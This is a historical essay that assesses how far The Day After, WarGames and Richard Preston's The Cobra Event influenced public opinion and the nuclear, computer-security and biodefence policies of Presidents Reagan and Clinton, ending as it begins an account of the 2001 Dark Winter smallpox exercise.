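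The publicity also affected the "before" surveys. More than 2,000 people saw the film at a preview in Lawrence on 12 October, with reporters from *Time*, *Newsweek* and other national media present, according to the University of Kansas' *ABC’s made-for-TV movie, The Day After, Filmed in Lawrence*. The telephone survey took its first measurement more than five weeks later, on the night of the broadcast, so it could show whether watching the film changed people's views but would have missed any change that the argument about the film had already caused. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and could detect more of the publicity's effect, but they were also more likely to pick up the effects of other events, such as the Soviet Union's withdrawal from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

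Fiske concluded in a review that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of their own political power, while Schofield and Pavelchak reported that it reduced that sense. This disagreement is harder to explain. Schofield and Pavelchak's sample may have been unusual, or their questions may have been better at detecting a drop. If the drop was real, it would help to explain why so little activism followed. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war a great deal and believing they could help to prevent it. A film that made people think more about nuclear war but feel less able to prevent it would leave many of them intending to act but not doing so.

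### A public that was already afraid

Americans were already afraid of nuclear war before ABC broadcast the film. Powell collected 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 about whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The average share who said yes was highest in 1982, at 40 per cent, and slightly lower in 1983, at about 39. The peak is uncertain because Powell averaged differently worded questions, some about the next few years and others about whether nuclear war was inevitable. But the figures give no sign that the film made Americans think war was more likely. Fear did remain high. In Gallup polls at the end of 1983, 52 per cent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at half or more, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. By 1989 the figure was 29 per cent.

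Worry did not change in the same way as expectation. One series of polls used the same question each time, so its results are easier to compare. The share of respondents who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51 per cent in June 1983 to 59 per cent in late September and 60 per cent in early December, less than three weeks after the film. Most of the increase happened before the broadcast, and the most likely cause is that a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing everyone on board. However, these polls would not show whether worry fell in October and rose again in November because of the film.

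The film and its publicity probably moved nuclear war up people's list of problems for a while. In a December poll, 18 per cent named something connected with nuclear war as the country's main concern, about twice the average for 1983, but 52 per cent named the economy.

Slower changes in opinion are also hard to attribute to the film. The share of Americans who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53 per cent in March 1982 to 63 per cent in November 1985. This rise matches what Schofield and Pavelchak found, but the astronomer Carl Sagan is another possible cause. On 30 October 1983, three weeks before the broadcast, he wrote in a Sunday newspaper supplement about "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken the sky and kill crops. On the discussion programme after the film, he told viewers that a real war would be even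 worse than the one they had just seen.

This fits Kingdon's view that symbols mostly reinforce existing concerns. It also suggests that the freeze campaigners were wrong to think they needed more public support. Most Americans had agreed with them for at least a year, but the Senate had still voted against them. Winning over more viewers would probably not have changed that. If *The Day After* influenced policy, it more likely did so through the few viewers who could make nuclear policy, including Reagan, who had watched it before it aired.

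## Whether The Day After changed Reagan's nuclear policy, 1981 to 1987

Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1983) called it "powerfully done" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". People who think the film changed American nuclear policy usually quote those words. He also wrote that ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 advertising slots, and that he could not tell whether the film would help the "anti nukes". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

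Some accounts give a later date for the viewing, and White House staff seem not to have known about it. On 3 November Hopkins, the aide who worried about the film's effect on the public, was still recommending that the president see it. On the night of the broadcast Reagan watched Errol Flynn in *The Adventures of Robin Hood*, according to Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy*.

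Reagan, the one person who could order a change in American nuclear policy, wrote down his reaction to The Day After the day he saw it. This unusually strong historical evidence shows that the film upset him and that he took from it a lesson he already believed, that the fear of retaliation prevents war.

Reagan mentioned the film again in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for Friday 18 November, two days before the broadcast. He called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and noted that Secretary of State George Shultz would appear on ABC straight afterwards. He wrote that the administration would "take it over" and argue that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". This makes it unlikely that the film had changed his mind.

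### The White House campaign

By then the White House had a publicity campaign ready. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's history of the administration's struggle with the nuclear freeze movement, describes a staff memo that listed 26 possible responses to the film. David Gergen, the communications director, wanted the public to ask how to prevent a nuclear holocaust, because he thought the only answer was to support Reagan's policies of deterrence and arms reduction.

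Officials placed six opinion articles in newspapers and appeared widely on radio and television. Twenty volunteers answered phone calls from the public, and a separate line let local talk shows reach specialists at the Defense Department. Citizens for America, a conservative lobby group, sent talking points to its organisers across the country, who held 110 press conferences the next morning. High Frontier, which campaigned for missile defence, offered a rival film that at least 40 television stations planned to show.

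Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, judges that the administration's campaign succeeded. Officials took unusual care not to attack the film or its makers in public, and they steered the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to ways of preventing it, where they had more to say. It is doubtful that this saved the administration any public support, because audience surveys suggest that the film would not have changed opinions about the freeze anyway.

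In a draft newspaper article for the campaign, Hopkins advised supporters of a strong defence not to quibble about the dialogue, criticise ABC or deny that a nuclear war could happen. He also wanted them to "put behind us the question of whether a nuclear war is winnable", since the film showed that it was not. The film probably made it harder for anyone in the government to talk about surviving in ditches again, but Hopkins conceded that a nuclear war was unwinnable in order to defend the existing policy.

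### The case for a "Reagan reversal"

The more ambitious claim is that Reagan's whole approach to the Soviet Union changed in the months around the broadcast. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued this in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), and HuffPost's *Able Archer 83* credits her as the first to identify the shift. The date matters because most people explain the end of the Cold War partly by the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader only in March 1985. If Reagan had already changed course by January 1984, something else must have caused the change.

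Reagan's tone toward the Soviet Union softened between 1983 and 1984. In March 1983 he called it an "evil empire". In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, he asked for a working relationship with Moscow and said that reducing the risk of nuclear war came first. He ended by imagining a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, stuck in a waiting room with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and asked whether they would argue about their governments or compare notes about their children and jobs. Maar reports that one bewildered member of staff asked "Who wrote this shit?" about the passage, which Reagan had written himself.

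A briefing on 18 November, the day Reagan called the film propaganda, links the film to the speech. In the White House Situation Room, Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took him through the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. In his diary, Reagan called this "a most sobering experience". In his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), he wrote that the sequence of events in the briefing resembled the one in ABC's film, and that people at the Pentagon who still thought a nuclear war was winnable were crazy.

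The film may well have made the briefing more frightening. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* explains, in its account of an earlier presidential briefing, that American war planners habitually counted blast damage but left out much of the damage from fire and radiation. (The archive is a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents.) Reagan had watched Missouri farmers die slowly of radiation sickness in the film, so he could imagine the effects the planners left out.

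The memoir is weaker evidence than the diary because Reagan published it seven years after the events, when he knew how they had turned out and had good reason to present himself as a peacemaker. Even so, he compared the film with the briefing and did not write that either had changed his policy.

### What Reagan believed before the film

Fischer's argument depends on Reagan having reversed his position, but Reagan had said many of the same things well before October 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* quotes him as saying in March 1982 that he did not believe there could be any winners in a nuclear war. In a radio address the next month, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", the sentence people now remember him for. Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that even in the "evil empire" speech, Reagan called for the eventual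 elimination of all nuclear weapons.

Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, traces this wish back to 1945. That December Reagan, then a film actor, planned to read an anti-nuclear poem at a Hollywood rally, but his studio, Warner Brothers, told him he could not. By 1963 he was arguing that the Soviet Union could not afford an arms race and would agree to deep cuts if the United States competed hard enough. In 1967 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California told him about missile defences. He liked the idea but did not endorse their designs, which used nuclear warheads to destroy incoming ones.

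On this account, Reagan's military build-up, which frightened many people, was meant to lead to disarmament. Secret directives from 1982 and early 1983 already listed negotiation with Moscow as one of the administration's three objectives. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for intercepting missiles. He imagined that the United States would eventually share the system so that every country could give up its nuclear weapons. Shultz was the only senior colleague who sympathised with this goal.

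Lettow gave this account in a lecture at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, on Reagan's birthday. Maar thinks such histories leave out domestic politics. In the spring of 1982 the freeze movement alarmed Reagan's staff, and one of them, James Cicconi, argued that they would never win over its supporters unless they adopted some of its language. Another memo, dated 16 April 1982, warned against deriding people who supported a freeze. Reagan gave his radio address the next day. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, who recalled that the White House saw the movement as a serious political threat for the 1984 election.

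The dispute about Reagan's motives is sharpest over the "zero option". On 18 November 1981, two years before he wrote about taking the film over, Reagan offered to cancel US plans to put Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own intermediate-range missiles. *Writing About Reagan* (McCormick, Colburn and colleagues, 2022) shows how differently his cabinet understood the offer. Weinberger favoured it because he thought it would reassure nervous allies, and he did not expect Moscow to agree. Alexander Haig, then the secretary of state, disliked it because he saw it as an obvious publicity stunt.

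Reagan's papers do not show clearly what he wanted. He rarely wrote on documents and often sat silently while his advisers argued, and he recalled that he sometimes made up his mind in the shower. Kenneth Adelman, who ran his arms control agency, said he had never met "an antinuclear hawk" before Reagan. I would not rely much on his sincerity. Whether Reagan hated nuclear weapons or only wanted to quieten the people who did, he had both the goal and the proposal before ABC finished the film.

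### An airliner and three exercises

Several other events could have changed Reagan's thinking in 1982 and 1983. One was the Soviet attack on the Korean airliner, flight 007, in September 1983. Reagan condemned it as an act of barbarism. It also fed an older fear, described in Unredacted's *Fermi, Reagan, and Trump* (2018), that a nuclear war could start because somebody misread an adversary or pressed the wrong button. The attack was an example of such a mistake. Miles quotes a senior KGB officer who privately told the head of East German intelligence that the Soviet Union would not have shot the plane down if it had known there were passengers on board.

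Reagan had also seen a nuclear war simulated by his own government. The 1983 briefing was not his first look at the subject, because he had received a full briefing on the war plan on 26 February 1982. Its outline included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans without civil defence. Three days later, an exercise called Ivy League 82 began. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, played the vice president. Reagan visited the players on the first day and saw a preview of the attack. His aide Thomas Reed remembered much of the map of the United States turning into "a sea of red". On the fourth day of the simulated war, Soviet missiles destroyed Washington and killed Rogers's character, and Helms ordered the retaliation.

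The CIA's *The Brink*, a review of a book about the period, credits the Ivy League exercise with giving Reagan a true appreciation of the war plan, but it misidentifies Rogers as an army general. The National Security Archive concludes that nobody knows what Reagan thought of the exercise. His diary for the day of his visit mentions only speeches he was working on. That September he signed a directive on hiding possible successors during a crisis, an arrangement that officials had rehearsed alongside the exercise. This link between a simulation and a decision is much better documented than any involving *The Day After*, although the decision was about keeping a government running during a nuclear war.

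The 1983 war game Proud Prophet ended in nuclear war. Weinberger and Vessey were among the lead players, and they followed standard American strategy as the crisis grew. According to Paul Bracken, a strategist who has written about the game, half a billion people died in the simulated first exchanges, and at least as many would have died later from radiation and starvation. Bracken thinks this outcome sobered the administration and moderated its language. Weinberger and Vessey briefed Reagan on the war plan that November, so he could have learned about the game from them. But the government has released little of the official report, and the National Security Archive found no evidence of whether Weinberger ever told Reagan about it.

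Able Archer 83 is the most famous of these exercises and the hardest to interpret. Each autumn NATO rehearsed how its headquarters would ask for and pass on permission to use nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. The nuclear part ran from 7 to 11 November. Many historians believe Soviet leaders suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

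A presidential board of intelligence advisers supported a similar view in a secret report, later declassified. According to History News Network, the board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", whereas a CIA review in 1984 had played down the danger. The board had access to all the American intelligence files, which could show what Soviet forces did but were a poor guide to Soviet leaders' thinking.

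Miles searched the archives of the Soviet Union's allies and interviews with Soviet officials, and found no sign that the leadership feared an attack. East German officers knew much of the exercise's script beforehand. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covered the exercise in barely more than a page. The KGB's project for detecting a surprise attack, which other historians describe as the source of the panic, was still a research programme, and its staff did not finalise their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 November and discussed domestic matters. This is strong evidence against the story that the exercise nearly led to nuclear war that week, though some of the most sensitive Soviet military files remain closed.

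To explain Reagan's change of tone, whether and when he thought Soviet leaders were frightened matters more than whether they were. In a 2009 interview reported by the National Security Archive, McFarlane said the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was on the president's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. He was speaking twenty-six years later, and his account fits poorly with other documents from the Archive, which indicate that American intelligence paid the exercise little attention until the following spring. According to talking points the Archive published, Reagan was still asking his ambassador in Moscow in early 1984 whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only pretending to.

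Reagan may have learned about Soviet fears before anyone told him about Able Archer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London spying for Britain, had reported that Moscow was worried about an American first strike. McFarlane recalled that the report "did bother" Reagan, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody had any such intention. He and Shultz discussed setting up channels to Moscow that day. Reagan's memoirs describe his surprise at how afraid Soviet leaders were (Bangor Daily News, 2013).

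That diary entry contains the best sign of a new approach, but the idea behind it did not come from *The Day After*. The film follows American characters and does not show how frightened people were in Moscow.

### Feelings, language and policy

*The Day After* clearly affected Reagan. He recorded his depression privately at the time, with no obvious reason to exaggerate. It is less clear how long the feeling lasted, since by November he was writing about the film as a problem for his publicity staff. He still remembered it when he wrote his memoir, so it probably stayed with him as an image of what the war plan meant. He had also reacted strongly to the thriller *WarGames* that year.

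The Day After probably had little effect on Reagan's language. His staff had to talk about the horror of nuclear war for a few weeks because of the film, but Reagan had been saying since 1982 that nobody could win one. His January 1984 speech was new in its friendlier tone towards Moscow. His worry about Soviet fears is one likely reason for the change, and the coming election is another. Reagan gave a third in the speech, when he said that the United States was in its strongest position in years to deal with the Soviet Union. By that reasoning, he could be conciliatory because the military build-up had worked.

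There is no good evidence that the film changed policy. The clearest test came within days of the broadcast, when the West German parliament voted on 22 November to accept the Pershing II missiles. The first arrived the next day. Reagan could have delayed the deployment, as many of the film's admirers hoped, but he went ahead even though the Soviet Union walked out of the arms talks in response. He also kept the Strategic Defense Initiative and the zero option, and in the January speech he offered Moscow no new terms on missiles.

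The historian Luc-André Brunet, interviewed in *'Can anybody hear us?'* (Brunet and Fryers, 2023), thinks it would be an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, but calls it "certainly one factor among many" behind the reversal. The first claim is sound, but "possibly" would be more accurate than "certainly" in the second, because nobody has found a document in which Reagan or an adviser gives the film as a reason for a decision.

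### The treaty and the telegram

The Day After's reputation for changing history depends mostly on its supposed role in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 and which eliminated more than 2,600 missiles. According to a popular story, Reagan then sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram telling him that his film had played a part in it. Some versions have the telegram arrive after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, more than a year before the treaty was signed.

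Meyer later called the telegram a myth. In a 2010 interview, he said the words came from a letter a friend had written to him. The story was easy to believe because Reagan was a former actor who loved films, and the treaty seemed a surprising thing for him to sign.

The 1987 treaty is less surprising given that Reagan had offered the same basic bargain, the zero option, in 1981. The treaty extended it to some shorter-range missiles, but the main change was that the Soviets now accepted it. At Reykjavik, Reagan proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev agreed on condition that the United States keep the Strategic Defense Initiative in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the meeting collapsed. Lettow recounts Reagan's anger at having come so close. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles, and the two governments finished the treaty that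 year.

Reagan himself still mattered. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was horrified by how much he was willing to give up at Reykjavik, and a more conventional president might never have made the offer or stuck to it for six years. But these are reasons to credit his long-standing wish to get rid of nuclear weapons and Gorbachev's willingness to make a deal more than a film he had watched once in 1983.

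The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. It addressed part of the danger in the film, where the war grows out of a crisis in Germany, because missiles based in Europe could reach their targets within minutes and left leaders little time to think. It did not cover intercontinental missiles, which destroy Kansas City in the film. Hopkins had made this distinction in the address he drafted for Reagan in November 1983, which attributed the film's destruction to intercontinental missiles. The United States still had such missiles in silos in Missouri when Reagan left office in January 1989.

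## WarGames, The Cobra Event and two presidential reviews, 1983 to 1998

Reagan saw *WarGames* (1983), another film about nuclear war, four months before he watched *The Day After*, and asked his officials whether its events could really happen. In the film, a teenager looking for an unreleased game has his computer dial one phone number after another. He gets into a computer at NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, mistakes a war simulation for a game and nearly starts a third world war.

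*WarGames* opened on Friday 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had arranged the screening. His parents had often had the Reagans to dinner when he was a boy, and in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls ringing Nancy Reagan's office after he saw her motorcade on a freeway. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at Camp David, remembers that Mrs Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, but he was referring to the hero's trick of working a payphone with the ring from a drinks can, which he had once done himself.

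On Wednesday 8 June 1983, Reagan met his senior national security officials and sixteen members of Congress to discuss missiles and arms talks. According to Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, *Dark Territory*, he put down his notes and described the plot of *WarGames* at length while some of the legislators tried not to smile. Then he asked General Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

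Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham, who had once worked at the NSA, knew that it had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned that those countries could some day do the same to the United States (Kaplan, 2016, *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*).

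### A weakness known since 1967

Willis Ware, an engineer who ran the computer science department at RAND, had described the problem in a paper in April 1967, shortly before the Pentagon launched the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. "Security and Privacy in Computer Systems" argued that a computer in a locked room was fairly safe, but that once people could reach it from outside, a skilled intruder could get into one part of a network and move through the rest. Defence contractors also wanted to keep secret and ordinary files on the same machine, so a spy could enter through the unprotected files and look for a way into the secret ones. The ARPANET's chief scientist begged his superior not to add a security requirement, saying it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

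The NSA also knew about the problem but avoided dealing with it for years. *American Cryptology Book IV*, an internal history of the agency, describes a 1972 test of a system that the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to use for secret files. The testers broke in, and one of them took control of the whole system from a distant terminal. But little happened until January 1981, when the Defense Department opened a small Computer Security Center.

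Ware then helped write the film. In 1980 Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, worried that no military computer would be connected to an ordinary telephone line. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, rang its press office and got an appointment with Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software. Ware told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open.

Reagan learned from *WarGames* what one of the film's advisers had been telling the Pentagon about its computers since 1967. The government already had the warning, but the film brought it to the president, whose questions generals had to answer within a week.

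### What the directive ordered

On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after he asked his question, Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually called NSDD-145. It warned that foreign nations were already exploiting weaknesses in electronic systems "extensively" and that terrorists and criminals could too.

The directive required agencies to secure every system that handled classified information. They also had to protect unclassified information if its loss could harm national security, with the level of protection matched to the threat. A steering group of cabinet members would oversee the work, and a committee chaired by whoever held Latham's post would write the detailed policies. The director of the NSA became "national manager", with authority to test government systems for weaknesses, approve security standards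 and review budgets.

NSDD-145 was narrower than Kaplan's account, which says it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including private ones. Private companies were to be "encouraged, advised, and, where appropriate, assisted", and the NSA could not inspect another department's facilities without the approval of that department's head. But the directive told officials to identify sensitive information held outside government, and a wary legislator could easily imagine this leading to further government involvement there.

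Kaplan, who used interviews and Reagan Library papers, traces a string of memos and studies from the president's question to the directive. The link is less clear in the best surviving evidence from the time, an early draft in the CIA's files titled *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had set up a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. Neither the draft nor the note mentions the film.

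The dates fit Kaplan's account, but they also fit a revision that was coming anyway. According to the NSA's history, the agency's director had stalled the Carter White House over who should control communications security, hoping for a better deal from Reagan's people. The history credits the directive to pressure from deGraffenreid and his colleagues, and to several security scares. One scare it lists, the exposure of the spy John Walker, cannot have mattered, because the FBI arrested him in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

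The government would probably have replaced Carter's policy without *WarGames*. The film's most likely contribution was to speed up the work and help get computers included. According to the CIA note, adding computers was the change that significantly altered the policy's scope, and Reagan had asked about computers. The film's influence is inferred from timing, however, and the NSA had its own reasons to want the larger role.

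### Why Congress took part of it back

The CIA note already called the NSA's proposed role "controversial". The NSA's main business was spying on foreigners, and the law barred it from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, did not want a secret presidential order to give such an agency power over civilian computers. The Department of Commerce, which had shared the work under Carter, wanted its responsibilities back and fought the NSA behind the scenes.

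The opponents grew more worried in October 1986, when the Systems Security Steering Group, part of the committee system created by NSDD-145, issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. The following year Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which Brooks promoted. The act left the security of classified and other national security systems to the NSA and made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, responsible for the government's other computers. The NSA remained an adviser because the bureau knew much less about computer security.

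President George H. W. Bush signed a revised version of NSDD-145 in July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992), so part of the policy lasted. But Kaplan found that senior officials lost interest. When intruders broke into military networks during Bill Clinton's presidency, the officials in charge had forgotten NSDD-145, if they had ever heard of it, and the threat shocked them as if it were new.

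### The first computer-crime law

People also credit *WarGames* with the first federal law against hacking, which Congress passed in October 1984 as part of a large crime bill. The law mainly protected classified information, financial records and government computers. Congress broadened it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that legislators watched clips from the film at hearings on whether such a law was needed.

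This is good evidence that they used the film to explain the problem, but Congress was already working on the problem eight months before *WarGames* opened. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) is the transcript of a hearing on 23 September 1982 about an earlier computer-crime bill.

In the summer of 1983 the FBI also caught a real group of intruders, Milwaukee teenagers known as the 414s after their telephone area code, who had got into dozens of prominent computers. One of them, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, appeared before a congressional subcommittee. Asked when he had begun to see an ethical problem, he replied, "When the FBI was at my door", according to the Associated Press (2015). The 414s make it much harder to isolate the film's effect on Congress. Members had real intruders to consider within weeks of its release, and the film helped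 people picture what those intruders were doing. With a bill already in circulation and a real teenager testifying, Congress would very likely have passed a law within a year or two even without the film.

The film was a poor guide to the main danger. *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), the report of a House Science and Technology subcommittee that heard from both Ware and one of the 414s, found that the press concentrated on hackers but that the greatest threat came from authorized users. The subcommittee recommended stricter vetting and better training for federal staff, and putting somebody clearly in charge. NSDD-145 met the last of these requests, and the GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, called it a positive step in line with the subcommittee's advice. The directive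 therefore suited the danger better than the film that prompted Reagan's question did. The officials who wrote it were thinking about foreign intelligence services and hardly at all about teenagers.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Fourteen years later another president asked officials about a story, Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in late 1997. In the novel, a terrorist combines parts of smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus and releases the result in New York, where victims chew their own flesh before they die. Preston had already written *The Hot Zone* (1994), a bestseller about Ebola and related viruses. For the novel he interviewed weapons scientists and officials, and he included a good deal of factual material about germ-weapons programmes.

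Clinton read *The Cobra Event* within a few months of its publication. Judith Miller and William Broad of the *New York Times* reported in August 1998 that it alarmed him so much that he told intelligence experts to assess its credibility. He also raised the subject with scientists. His question was harder to answer than Reagan's because nobody had built a virus like the one in the novel. But specialists could tell him that anthrax and smallpox would kill large numbers of people, and that the country had no civilian stockpile of medicines for such an attack.

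In March 1998 about forty officials held a simulation of their own, in which they talked through an attack near the Mexican border that used an invented cross between smallpox and the Marburg virus. During the exercise they ran short of vaccine and disagreed about who was in charge.

On 10 April Clinton and members of his cabinet met a small group of outside experts at the White House. The group included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist who had been warning about germ weapons since the 1960s, and Craig Venter, who was about to race the government to sequence the human genome. The experts later recommended in writing that the government stockpile vaccines and drugs for civilians.

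On 22 May Clinton announced in a speech at the Naval Academy that the government would do so. He also issued two directives that day. PDD-62 reorganised counter-terrorism and created the post of national coordinator, which went to Richard Clarke of the National Security Council staff. PDD-63 concerned computer networks, power grids and similar systems, and overlapped with NSDD-145 of 1984. In June Clinton asked Congress for an extra $294 million, and Congress provided $51 million to start the stockpile. The following January he requested about $1.4 billion for defence against chemical and biological terrorism.

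The government had already been moving in the same direction for three years, so the novel doesn't explain all of this. In March 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing about a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital. Investigators then learned that the cult had also tried to spread anthrax. That June Clinton signed an earlier counter-terrorism directive, PDD-39, and in 1996 Congress paid for training to help American cities respond to chemical and biological attacks.

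Iraq was a second cause. In 1995 it admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had made biological weapons, and its quarrel with the inspectors became a crisis the winter Clinton read the book. In November 1997 the defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city, and a month later he announced that the military would vaccinate all American troops against it. Clarke and Lederberg were already pressing for more action at home.

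Clinton would almost certainly have increased biodefence spending even without Preston's novel. The novel more plausibly explains his personal interest, and it may have brought forward the April meeting and the civilian stockpile that resulted. Even for these effects, the evidence is weaker than in Reagan's case. It consists mostly of what officials told journalists, and no published memo gives the novel as a reason for the spending.

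The stockpile still exists. It made its first emergency delivery to New York on 11 September 2001 and supplied antibiotics a few weeks later, when somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators and killed five people. Antibiotics suited that attack but would have been useless against the virus in Preston's novel. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender worked at an American army biodefence laboratory, so here too the danger seems to have come from somebody with authorised access.

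### What the two cases have in common

In both cases one reader or viewer mattered far more than the rest of the audience. Millions of people saw *WarGames*, but of those viewers only Reagan was necessary for NSDD-145. Campaigners hoped the broadcast of *The Day After*, by contrast, would have its effect through public opinion.

The presidents also asked questions that experts could check. Latham could answer "Could someone break into our computers?" within days. *The Day After* affected Reagan's mood but didn't give him a question for his staff. Missile defence shows what can happen when nobody checks. New America describes a group of science-fiction writers and aerospace specialists who sent Reagan reports on space weapons, and says that he used some of their language in his 1983 speech on the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan was already interested in missile defence, but he announced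 the programme after little or no consultation with his own experts. The government went on to spend billions of dollars on it and intercepted few missiles.

Finally, the NSA had a draft proposal ready, and Lederberg had been making his arguments for decades. In Kingdon's terms, each president's curiosity opened a policy window for people who had been waiting for one. Those people were not neutral, though. Latham, who had worked at the NSA, told Reagan that the problem was worse than he thought and then became the main author of a policy that enlarged the agency. Thomas Monath, one of the experts who advised Clinton to stockpile vaccines, was an executive at a company that developed them. Both warnings were sound, but when a president asks a policy's advocates whether a frightening story is realistic, they will usually say yes.

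### Stories that led nowhere

These two cases are famous because a presidential review followed each of them. Weinberg wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that he had watched hundreds of films with Reagan and that *WarGames* was the only one he knew to have affected the president's thinking in office. According to *AMMC #2*, a film newsletter, Reagan saw two other films that same weekend, *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*, a thriller about judges who arrange the killing of acquitted criminals. Neither is known to have affected policy.

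It is hard to say how often a story leads to a review, because the cases in which one did not are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that a president watches 300 films, ten of them show a weakness the government could repair, and one of those ten leads to a review. The success rate is one in ten for films that show such a weakness and one in 300 overall. A historian who starts from the review cannot calculate either rate, and could easily believe that the rate is high.

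Film advisers may make the same mistake. The social scientist David Kirby uses "WarGames Effect" for scientists' attempts to win support for a cause by helping to make frightening films about it. He told MEL Magazine that advisers on *Outbreak* (1995), about a deadly virus in a Californian town, had done something similar. Nobody credits *Outbreak* with a presidential directive, although Clinton was already president and the Tokyo attack came ten days after the film opened.

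Some effects must also go unrecorded. Weinberg was often in the room, but he lists only one film and leaves out *The Day After*, which had also troubled Reagan. People notice what presidents watch, and journalists have since told a similar story about Joe Biden, artificial intelligence and a *Mission: Impossible* film. But if a budget official had read *The Cobra Event* and added a line for antibiotics, probably nobody would have known that the novel was the reason.

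For a fairer test, a researcher could take the complete list of films shown at Camp David, pick out those about a danger that the government could reduce, and look for any official question or decision within two years of each showing. The researcher would also need to check similar dangers that no film had covered, because governments sometimes act on those as well. Until somebody does this, *WarGames* is good evidence that a film can reach a president and produce a review, but very little evidence of how likely the next film is to do the same.

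## Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccination campaign, 2001 to 2003

Dark Winter was an exercise held on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. About a dozen people, most of them former officials, played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack on the United States. The organisers deliberately chose players whom serving officials would listen to, whereas *WarGames* had reached a president because one of its writers knew the president's family.

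Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign led by the epidemiologist Donald Henderson wiped it out in the late 1970s. Officially, only two laboratories kept the virus, one American and one Russian. But defectors had revealed that the Soviet Union had produced it by the ton as a weapon, and nobody could be sure where all of it had gone. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so most Americans had little or no immunity.

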